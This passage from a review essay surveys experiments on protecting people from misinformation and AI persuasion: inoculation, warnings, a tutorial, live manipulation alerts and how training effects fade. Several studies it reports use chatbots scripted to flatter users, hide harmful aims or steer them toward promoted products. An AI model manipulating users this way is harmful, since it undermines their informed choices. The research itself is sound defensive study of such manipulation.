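*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger analysis by researchers who support inoculation, applied the same theory to 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious of news in general.

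Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found the combined results of 33 experiments persuasive enough to move back toward thinking that inoculation works. But all the data came from the researchers' extended group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognize, combining them wouldn't remove it. Results from other groups therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.

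Results also vary between videos. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people. All three helped people detect manipulative content without changing how they saw other content, but only the video on polarization clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

In another reply, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) accept part of the criticism and try to fix the games by adding an exercise at the end. In one version, players rated a headline, chose which technique it used, if any, and then learned whether they were right. Across six experiments, adding such exercises improved discernment compared with the game by itself. In the versions built into the games, most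 of the gain came from recognizing real news, which is the improvement needed if the original game makes people too suspicious. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. In the surveys inside Bad News, the largest was 0.19 standard deviations, and those surveys didn't randomly assign players to get feedback.

The critics have also tested feedback without teaching any techniques. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026), people studied labeled examples of true and false headlines, then sorted new ones and learned at once whether they were right. The first experiment, with 214 people, produced only weak evidence of improvement. In the second, the researchers added badges for good performance, and the effect shrank. They suspected that the badges discouraged people by showing them that their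 results got worse as the headlines got harder. In the third, with 438 people, they put the hardest headlines first and found strong evidence of improvement.

Both sides therefore have some evidence that practice with feedback helps. It also helped people recognize AI-written text in the experiment by Milička and colleagues. People seldom get feedback in real conversations with chatbots, so a course would have to provide it, using examples whose accuracy the trainers already know.

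### Recognizing a technique is not the same as judging a claim

People can recognize that a headline plays on their emotions without knowing whether it is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 online participants. They based the headlines on real content, some true and some false, and separately varied whether each headline used emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped participants identify it but didn't make them better at telling truth from falsehood.

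Suppose, for instance, that emotional language appears in 60 of the 100 misleading posts in the earlier example and in 40 of the 100 fair ones. A person who recognizes emotional language perfectly and flags every post that uses it will flag 60 misleading posts and 40 fair ones. The untrained person did better, because she also flagged 60 misleading posts but only 30 fair ones.

Fair posts often use emotional language. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable news sources, in which 52 percent evoked negative sentiment and only 18 percent were neutral. Seabrooke and colleagues note that polarization is also common in reputable newspapers.

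The choice of test items may explain part of the conflict with the meta-analysis. If the unreliable items in an experiment use the techniques from the training and the reliable ones don't, participants can answer correctly just by recognizing a technique. Pennycook and colleagues argue that earlier work relied largely on invented material that made no true or false claims. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both their paper and the meta-analysis, so the disagreement isn't only between rival camps.

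The video did improve truth discernment when Pennycook and colleagues combined it with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. People improved because they believed more of the true headlines. A course on manipulation techniques should therefore teach people to ask whether a claim is true as well as to name the technique.

People may also fail to use the skill when nobody asks them to. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in a simulated feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). Inoculation made people engage less with emotional posts only when every post in the feed was artificial and relevant to the task.

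### Do the techniques persuade anyone?

Teaching people to recognize a technique protects them only if the technique would otherwise have influenced them. Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, tested how seven common techniques affected people's agreement with true and false statements about climate change. The experiment included 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland.

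Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly because people agreed less with true claims. The effect on false claims depended on the technique:

| Technique | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones |
| Black-and-white fallacy (pretending there are only two options) | Raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones |
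| Name-calling | Lowered agreement with both |
| Thought-terminating cliché (a stock phrase that shuts down discussion) | Lowered agreement with both |

The other three techniques were sowing doubt, loaded language and appealing to what everyone else believes.

People seem to need little training against name-calling, since it already puts them off. The *Star Wars* video seems more useful, because it covers one of the two techniques that favored false claims. Appeals to authority are harder to teach about, because people cite experts in sound arguments too. A person who learns to distrust every mention of an expert will reject much of the best evidence. She still has to check sources to tell good appeals from bad ones.

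These results concern brief statements on a single topic. Name-calling might still help a post spread or encourage people who already agree with it, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people with extreme views on climate change were more responsive to the techniques than those with moderate views. An average across everyone can therefore hide larger effects on some groups.

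### When the persuader stays calm

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies for conversational AI, supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive, and this training barely covers that style. Suppose a campaign chatbot writes, "According to the state budget office, this plan would save a household like yours $400 a year." The only technique in the message is an appeal to authority, which an honest answer would also contain. It doesn't insult anyone, stir up anger or hint at a conspiracy. A voter can't tell from the chatbot's tone whether the budget office published that figure.

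Training could make people less careful. Someone who learns that manipulation usually sounds emotional may assume that a calm message is honest. No experiment seems to have tested this risk, but training could reduce it by including calm false claims and emotional true ones among its examples.

Trainers could also teach people to recognize the techniques that AI persuaders use, such as making many claims at once or mentioning only the facts that favor one side. But honest assistants also make many claims at once, so recognizing that style does little to help a person judge whether the claims are true.

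Issue-specific inoculation avoids this problem because it deals with the claim itself. If election officials expect chatbots to give out a false voting deadline, they can warn people and publish the correct date. The warning applies even if a chatbot states the wrong date politely. But someone has to predict the claim, and a chatbot can make a different one to each voter. Komissarov cites a meta-analysis that found inoculation also gives some protection against arguments it didn't cover. Most of that research predates persuasive chatbots, although researchers have begun to test inoculation against AI-written text.

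Even people who recognize manipulation may go along with it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with AI that used scripted manipulation. They flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic replies, in which the AI flattered them or agreed too readily, and sycophancy also produced the highest compliance rate, 77 percent. People less susceptible to misinformation flagged more manipulation but were not noticeably less likely to follow the AI's recommendations.

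### Practicing with a chatbot

Komissarov proposes that AI courses let students experience chatbot failures such as flattery and invented citations, on the theory that being fooled once in a safe setting teaches more than a warning. The proposal is based on informal classroom observations and has not been tested.

Szabó and colleagues tested a more structured version, in which people argued with a chatbot called Forty, built on GPT-4o. They recruited 65 people for four online lessons, each about a different health misconception. A lesson began with a true claim, and participants rated how certain they were of it on a 15-point scale. They then prepared in one of these ways:

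- Reading information about the topic
- Researching a weakened piece of misinformation and writing a refutation
- Developing and rehearsing refutations in a conversation with Forty
- No preparation, as a comparison

Participants rated their certainty again, read a five-paragraph attack on the true claim and gave a final rating. The attack was professionally written and used citations that didn't support it, so it resembled AI persuasion more than the posts in Bad News do. The researchers could compare each person's ratings across several conditions, which makes a small sample more informative.

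After the researchers adjusted for how susceptible people were to begin with, talking with Forty increased resistance more than reading or writing did. They describe this advantage as "nuanced". Forty may have helped because a chatbot, unlike a fixed lesson, can respond to a person's own views and objections.

However, the attack came right after the lesson, and it was a fixed text, so a participant who had learned to answer its main point never faced a follow-up, as she would with an AI persuader. And since the original claims were all true and the attacks all misleading, the results could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. A stronger test would add lessons that start from a common false belief and present a sound argument against it.

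## What has been tested directly against AI persuasion?

A few experiments have tested warnings, training and live alerts against AI persuaders or AI-written text. Several of the warnings and alerts reduced AI's influence, some by half or more, but researchers nearly always measured the effect in the same session. The evidence for a longer training course is weaker and comes mainly from one small study.

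### Short warnings

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with Americans recruited online. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

Before the chat, some participants read a warning of about 60 words that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which answer the AI would argue for.

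The warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points in the housing experiment. In the other experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points. Pooling the results as percentages gives the headline figure of 48 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 60.

The earlier estimate was about 4 points, but averaging the effects directly in points gives about 2. The larger housing experiment probably explains much of the gap. It was more precise, so it gets more weight in the average in points, and its outcome combined five measures, on which people may have moved less to begin with. Such a warning might therefore reduce the effect of AI persuasion on a voter who reads it by 2 to 4 points.

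The reduction was fairly consistent across topics and across factual and emotional appeals. Dropouts don't seem to explain it. In the second experiment, 11.6 percent of the people assigned to the specific warning then quit, compared with 7.9 percent of those who got no warning, but the reduction is still 46 percent without the specific-warning group.

A more serious weakness is that people rated their views right after the chat. Someone who has just read that AI can manipulate people may be reluctant to admit that the chat changed her mind. The housing experiment partly guarded against this by having people choose which of two charities should get $100, but that was only one of its five measures.

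### Why a warning might work

Orchinik and Rand drew on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once people recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, they can use this knowledge to interpret the attempt and respond to it. For example, a shopper who is told that a coat suits her takes the remark as an opinion if it comes from a friend, but as part of a pitch if it comes from a salesperson on commission. She can then discount the salesperson's remark, argue with it, or buy the coat anyway because she likes it.

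On this account, a warning helps only if it brings to mind something people weren't already thinking about. That could explain why labeling a chatbot as AI made no difference in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where at least 98 percent of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without a label. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, participants scored 0.71 points higher on a 7-point measure of persuasion knowledge. They also reported arguing back more, without being noticeably angrier. These results fit the model, but they don't prove that recognizing the persuasion caused the resistance, because the researchers took these measures after participants had rated their attitudes.

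The model may also explain why the specific warning did hardly any better than the general one. Once people suspect that they are being persuaded, they can usually tell in which direction after a message or two. But the comparison was imprecise, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### When the chatbot is right

Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to argue for the economists' view, while staying truthful, in a three-round conversation with each participant.

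Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version also described the politics of OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman and included a photo of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning, 0.93 points after the milder warning, and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the correction by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

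The warnings worked whether or not they were true. Democrats read that the model leaned toward Republican sources, and Republicans read the opposite about the same model, yet the effect didn't differ detectably between the parties. Campaigns could therefore misuse such warnings, just as they could misuse inoculation.

People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. Tomaino's experiments suggested that arguing back can protect people from an AI persuader, but here it helped them hold on to mistaken beliefs, so it is useful only if people are also willing to concede.

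The partisan warnings lowered general trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand's warning had no detectable effect on it. A neutral description of what operators can do may reduce that trust less than an accusation of bias, though either kind of warning could keep people from accepting good arguments.

### A course in which people play the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tests a more ambitious intervention, a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic. The learner plays a language model and goes through the three stages of its training:

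1. She predicts the next word in a text, and sees how a model can pick up stereotypes and manipulative language from what people have written.
2. She imitates sample answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight.
3. She chooses the better of two acceptable answers, and sees how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

After each answer, the learner sees her score change and gets a short explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to take the tutorial or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with one of three GPT-4o agents. The table shows how many people paid the agent or chose the hotel it promoted.

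| Agent's aim | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Get a donation for Save the Children | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Get money without a specific cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Get the user to book a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

The researchers found that the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent (p = 0.045), after adjusting for the scenario and for differences such as experience with AI. If the tutorial had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4.5 percent of the time.

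This result is fragile. The confidence interval for the reduction in the odds runs from 1 to 66 percent. Comparing the two overall percentages without adjustment gives a p-value of about 0.06, and the effect wasn't statistically significant in any single scenario. By chance, more of the tutorial group also got the scenario where few people paid. If both groups had the same mix of scenarios, the overall gap would be about 9 percentage points instead of 11.

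The agent that asked for money without a cause comes closest to a scam, and 11 people in each group gave money to it. The tutorial group was somewhat less likely to donate to a real charity, so the training may have made people resist requests in general. Among those who gave, the tutorial group gave more to the charity and less to the scam-like agent, which hints at better judgment. But the scam comparison includes only 22 people, and nobody in the study spent real money.

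The researchers also examined whether the tutorial worked by raising AI literacy or by lowering trust in AI. If it did, people with more literacy or less trust should have been harder to persuade. The tutorial group rated its own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55 versus 51 out of 70), but people with higher scores were about as easy to persuade as everyone else. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups and didn't predict who was persuaded.

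Trainers can't assume that a course protects people just because it raises their AI literacy scores. Most of the questions were about how well people understood and used AI. Only two covered whether they could notice and prevent AI's influence on their decisions, and the groups hardly differed on those. The tutorial may have worked by making people think about persuasion shortly before they encountered it, or much of the effect may be due to chance. Course designers will need a larger study to know which parts of the 15-minute tutorial to keep.

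### Inoculation against AI-written articles

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI-written article was hard to counter, even though an article, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a reader's objections. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read an article. For most of them, it was one that the researchers had made with ChatGPT 3.5 to promote trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with statements on the topic.

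Some participants first read an inoculation passage about why AI-written text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but didn't reliably reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which advises users to check important information, had no detectable effect in the first experiment.

The second experiment added a 77-word debunking after the article. It informed readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed common criticisms of the theory. The published test statistics imply the following reductions in the article's influence:

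| Intervention | Share of the article's influence removed | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, first experiment | About 11% | Yes |
| Inoculation, second experiment | About 30% | Yes (p = 0.071) |
| Debunking | About 43% | Unlikely |
| Inoculation and debunking | About 76% | Very unlikely |

Spearing and colleagues concluded that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. But the best estimate is that about a quarter remained. Debunking also wasn't reliably better than inoculation in a direct comparison.

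Inoculated readers may have become suspicious without knowing enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. The debunking gave readers specific criticisms, but these also argued for the other side, so some of its effect may be ordinary persuasion rather than correction. Like issue-specific inoculation, debunking also requires knowing what the AI claims, which is difficult when it chats with each voter in private.

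The wording of the warning may matter too. The first inoculation passage mainly covered AI's errors and biases, while the second also described people who use AI to mislead others. Orchinik and Rand's warning also mentioned that people can prompt AI to persuade. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that warnings about intent will work better than warnings about mistakes, and these results weakly support this. But the second inoculation experiment also used a different article, so the comparison is only suggestive.

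Warnings about AI errors can help in some settings. In an experiment set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants either how accurate an AI's recommendations were or how likely they were to be wrong. Emphasizing the risk of error did more than emphasizing accuracy to stop people from following wrong suggestions and picking up the AI's bias. However, the AI only gave biased advice and did not argue with participants who disagreed.

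### Alerts during the conversation

A person may forget a warning by the time the chatbot does something manipulative, so two groups of researchers built tools that alert people during the chat.

In the experiment on AI Watchdog by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, an animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. The alert showed the suspected type of manipulation, such as flattery or favoring a brand, and a question meant to make the user reconsider the message. The researchers compared two versions of the alert with two versions of an advance briefing on the same types of manipulation. Each group had 30 people.

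| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing before the chat | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts reliably reduced compliance. In one choice, half of the people without help picked a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got the alerts. Requiring a written answer had no detectable extra benefit, although the researchers had expected one.

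The briefings are closer to training than the alerts are, and their results are promising. Together, the two briefed groups followed the recommendations about 12 percentage points less often than the group without help. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers didn't plan that comparison, and neither briefing was clearly effective by itself.

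The alerts changed what people chose without clearly improving their ability to recognize manipulation. Across all groups, 80 percent of people never flagged a manipulative message, though those who had just seen an alert may have thought it pointless to flag the message themselves. People who got dismissible alerts also didn't report noticing more manipulation afterward. In another experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people noticed that an assistant was steering their purchases but still often chose the promoted product.

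About a third of the alerts the dismissible group saw were for messages that the researchers hadn't scripted as manipulative. The alerts may also have put people off good advice, which the compliance figures wouldn't show because they cover only manipulative recommendations. None of the decisions had real consequences.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed tool on people seeking everyday advice from a chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, users of the tool saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive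 it might serve. A summary tracked the tactics across the conversation.

Among the 488 participants, those without the tool moved 15.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with the tool moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. People chose their topic from the statements they had rated lowest, so some of the movement in both groups may be regression to the mean, but that would not explain the 12-point gap between them.

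Even with the tool, people offered no resistance to the AI in 40.5 percent of their messages. They disputed the substance of its advice in 28.4 percent and challenged its motives in only 4.6 percent. People who resisted less shifted more, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The tool also had an advantage it wouldn't have in real life, because its labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which recorded the tactic and the incentive before each reply. When Smith and colleagues had another AI infer the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more than chance would predict, though the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. AI Watchdog's detector did much better, matching the script about 80 percent of the time, but it had to find only five types of manipulation, which the researchers had written into the chat. Neither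 experiment shows that a tool could reliably spot subtle manipulation by an unfamiliar chatbot.

### A competence or a cue?

The table compares the main results. None of these experiments included a test on a later day, and neither tool study tested users after taking the tool away.

| Intervention | AI persuader or text | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning (Orchinik and Rand) | GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 arguing about politics | Attitude shift | 48% smaller, or roughly 2 to 4 points | Right after the chat |
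| Warning of partisan bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | GPT-4.1 correcting economic beliefs | Drop in agreement with the mistaken belief | 28% smaller with the stronger warning | Right after the chat |
| 15-minute tutorial (*Train Yourself as an LLM*) | GPT-4o asking for money or promoting hotels | Paying or choosing the promoted hotel | 48% complied, compared with 59% | Same session |
| Inoculation (Spearing and colleagues) | Article made with ChatGPT 3.5 | Agreement with the article's position | No reliable reduction | After about a minute |
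| Inoculation and debunking (Spearing and colleagues) | Article made with ChatGPT 3.5 | Agreement with the article's position | About 76% of the influence removed | After about a minute |
| Advance briefing (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | GPT-4o with scripted manipulation | Following manipulative recommendations | About 60%, compared with 72%; uncertain | During the chat |
| Dismissible alerts (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | GPT-4o with scripted manipulation | Following manipulative recommendations | 54%, compared with 72% | During the chat, with the tool on |
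| Tags and explanations (Smith and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a hidden aim | Belief shift | 3.3 points, compared with 15.3 | Right after the chat |

A warning could build a small competence. Someone who learns that a chatbot's operator can prompt it to argue one side can use that fact with any chatbot, at any time. The general warning's success fits this idea, since people didn't need to know this particular AI's goal.

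But a warning could also work just as a cue, by directing attention for a few minutes. Vicente and Matute's result looks more like a cue. A 90 percent accuracy rate and a 10 percent error rate contain the same information, so people who respond differently to them haven't learned different facts about the AI. The dismissible alerts in AI Watchdog also seem to have acted as cues, because they changed people's choices without measurably improving recognition.

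Researchers could separate the two explanations by warning people, waiting a few weeks without reminding them, and then having them talk to either a misleading chatbot or an honest one. If the warned people resisted only the misleading one, they would have gained a competence. If they resisted neither, the original warning was probably a cue that had worn off.

The same approach would work for live alerts. People could use a tool for several conversations, then continue without it and be compared with people who had never used it. Highlighted examples might teach them what to look for, as practice with feedback did for news headlines. They might also learn to rely on the tool and treat any message without an alert as safe. That would be risky even with the tool running, since AI Watchdog missed about one in eight of the scripted manipulations.

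## How long do the effects of training last?

Most training effects shrink within weeks, and a single short lesson can lose nearly all its benefit within days if people never use what they learned. The effects that lasted for months came from courses with plenty of practice. This evidence comes from research on misinformation, propaganda, security warnings and political forecasting. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly training fades against an AI persuader.

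### Why effects fade

The simplest reason the effects of training fade is that people forget what they learned. How they learned it affects how quickly they forget. Students who learned to use frequency trees still remembered how five weeks later, while others who learned Bayes's rule had forgotten it.

People can also lose the motivation to use what they remember. A voter who has just read a warning about chatbots is on her guard. After two months and many harmless chats, she may still remember the warning but see no reason to act on it.

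A third reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning they have seen before. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a key reason why computer security warnings are largely ineffective. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), activity in visual areas dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice.

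Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, observed the same problem in everyday phone use. Over three weeks, people who installed apps on their own devices became much less likely to heed the privacy warnings. The decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Brain scans in the same research showed that attention partly recovered between workdays, so a monthly reminder may lose its effect more slowly than a daily one.

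Vance, Eargle and colleagues suggest in *The Fog of Warnings* that habituation may spread from one kind of message to another, so people who have learned to ignore routine notifications may ignore security warnings too. This could be one reason ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no detectable effect in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, although they didn't test that explanation.

Repetition therefore has two opposite effects. Repeating a lesson helps people remember it, but repeating a warning can teach them to ignore it.

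### A month after a text, a game or a video

The most detailed study of fading is Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans, using three kinds of inoculation:

- A text about the scientific consensus on climate change, which prepared readers for a misleading petition that disputes it
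- The Bad News game
- A 30-second video about manipulative emotional language

Some participants also got a booster after about nine days. The text booster repeated the same message, and the game booster was a new five-minute version. The table shows the effects relative to untrained people, in standard deviations.

| Format | Right after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
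|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each experiment measured something different. People who read the text later estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and they could do well by remembering the answer from the text. The game changed how reliable people found misleading posts, which could reflect either better judgment or more suspicion. The video experiment had the most useful test because people rated manipulative and neutral versions of the same news stories.

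The text's effect lost about half its strength in the first 8 days, but only about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. If it had kept fading at the initial rate, it would have been about 0.07 after 29 days instead of 0.28. Maertens and colleagues compare this pattern to an ordinary forgetting curve. But they tested different people at each point, and nearly half of those due to return after a month dropped out or missed the window, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

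The video's effect seems to have lasted best, but its viewers all took the rating test right after watching, which gave them a chance to practice. In the earlier video experiments, which tested separate groups at each time point, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two weeks.

In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues report two experiments, with 503 and 673 people. Some people took a test immediately after watching a video, and others took their first test 48 hours later. Those who waited did no better than an untrained group (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). The results for a game were very similar. According to a review, *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, the benefits of Bad News lasted when researchers kept testing the players but disappeared within two months when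 they didn't.

A test right after the lesson may itself make the lesson last, which is a problem for much of the research on training. Someone who sees a prebunking video as an online ad won't take a test afterward, so her protection could fade much faster than a follow-up study suggests. If so, trainers could also make their lessons last longer by including a short quiz, which is easy to add.

### Memory and threat

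McGuire thought that a feeling of threat motivates people to resist. Maertens and colleagues compared this explanation with a simpler one, that people resist for as long as they remember the lesson. They gave participants a 12-question test on the lesson and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. In all three formats, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Motivation seemed to help mainly by making people remember more.

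The last video experiment, which 2,220 people completed, used different boosters to try to separate the two. One repeated the original video. Another repeated the explanation of emotional language without the warning. A third had emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but no explanation.

| Second video, shown after 9 days | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 |
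| Warning only | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.25 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 |

The warning by itself added almost nothing, which supports the memory explanation. However, it also did not increase people's motivation, so the experiment did not test what greater motivation would have done.

Memory doesn't explain all of the results either. The explanation-only booster had a larger effect on people's judgment than watching the original video again, even though it improved memory test scores slightly less (by 0.54 questions, compared with 0.66). Perhaps the warning in the original video distracted people from the lesson the second time, or the gap between the two groups was partly due to chance.

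People can also keep a skill after they forget learning it, according to PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*. PERIL, a research lab that studies extremism and promotes prebunking, ran two experiments in 2026 with the organization Boundless. The first followed 2,394 US adults, some of whom watched a short video about manufactured doubt, the tactic of raising misleading questions about settled facts. The participants then tried to recognize the tactic in a post on an unrelated subject.

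| When tested | Watched a video | Watched nothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| About 2 weeks later | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| About 4½ weeks later | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The gap shrank by more than half because the untrained people improved; the viewers didn't get worse. The untrained people probably improved because the tests gave them practice, as happened to the untrained students in the experiment by Steib and colleagues. Without those tests, the untrained group might have stayed at 43 percent, but the viewers might also have forgotten more.

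By the last test, 57 percent of the viewers could no longer recall the video, but they still recognized the tactic more often than people who had never seen one. So lasting protection may depend more on retaining the skill than on remembering the lesson. These results come from a short brief that concludes prebunking is ready to scale but gives no margins of error or dropout rates, so they deserve less weight than results from a full paper. PERIL did report some unfavorable results, including that the effect of the shortest video with an AI presenter, at about 20 seconds, held up less well over time.

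### Does longer teaching last longer?

A much longer course had effects that lasted for months. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, to teach students aged 13 to 18 about health misinformation. About 13,500 students in 583 villages took part. Students in roughly half the villages took the misinformation course, which had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so both groups had new teachers and time with their classmates.

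The classes covered biases in thinking, ways to check sources and claims, and how to talk to relatives who spread misinformation. Soon after the last class, trained students were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true health claims from false ones. About four months later, the researchers phoned a random sample of 2,059 students and found that the trained students' advantage was 0.26, or about four-fifths of the original effect. Trained students also did better on political news, which the course had deliberately avoided.

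Right after the course, trained students had become slightly more skeptical of true claims as well as false ones. Four months later, they still believed fewer false claims, but their extra skepticism about true ones was no longer detectable.

As in PERIL's experiment, the trained students kept a skill without being able to describe the lesson. They were no better than the other students at questions about the biases they had studied in the second class. They may also have rehearsed the material at home with their summary sheets and homework. Their parents became better at judging health claims too, which suggests that families talked about the lessons.

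The Bihar course may have succeeded partly because it provided six hours of training. Badrinathan's earlier experiment, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, studied 1,224 people in India during the 2019 elections and found that one hour of in-person training had no overall effect on their ability to identify misinformation. But the Bihar course also had government backing, homework, classmates, younger participants and a less partisan subject, any of which could also explain the different result.

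Amar and colleagues couldn't afford to test courses of different lengths. When they compared students by attendance, they found no benefit from fewer than two classes, and most benefits required three. But students chose how many classes to attend, and those who kept coming may have been more interested from the start.

Forecasting tournaments suggest that even short training can have lasting effects. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied volunteers who estimated the probability of events such as a missile test or a no-fly zone. Over four tournaments, each lasting most of a year, some volunteers received training in probabilistic reasoning, which included learning to start from how often similar events had happened before. The training took less than an hour but improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent, and the trained forecasters were still more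 accurate than the others at the end of each tournament.

The improvement was modest. Chang and colleagues used Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A score 10 percent lower would be 0.162, which she would have gotten by saying about 71.5 percent. The researchers revised the training for each tournament, so the results don't show that the effects of one hour of training lasted four years.

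The forecasters practiced for months by applying what they had learned to new questions. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, they saw their accuracy scores and rankings as each question closed. The Bihar course also included practice, because every class reviewed earlier material. Maertens and colleagues found that their 30-second video could work as well as a version nearly two minutes long. The effects of longer courses may therefore last mainly because the courses leave room for practice, though no experiment has varied length and practice separately.

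Talking to chatbots every day won't necessarily keep a voter's training fresh, because she seldom gets the feedback that the forecasters did.

### When people lose an AI aid

Live help could make up for the fading effects of training if people learned from it. Liudmila Zavolokina's team tested this with a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to mark propaganda in news articles. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), they randomly assigned 506 people to five groups. Three groups read an article with different versions of the extension, which highlighted suspicious passages and added explanations, background facts or both. They then read a second article without it. The other two groups read only the second article, one of them after reading an overview of 14 propaganda techniques.

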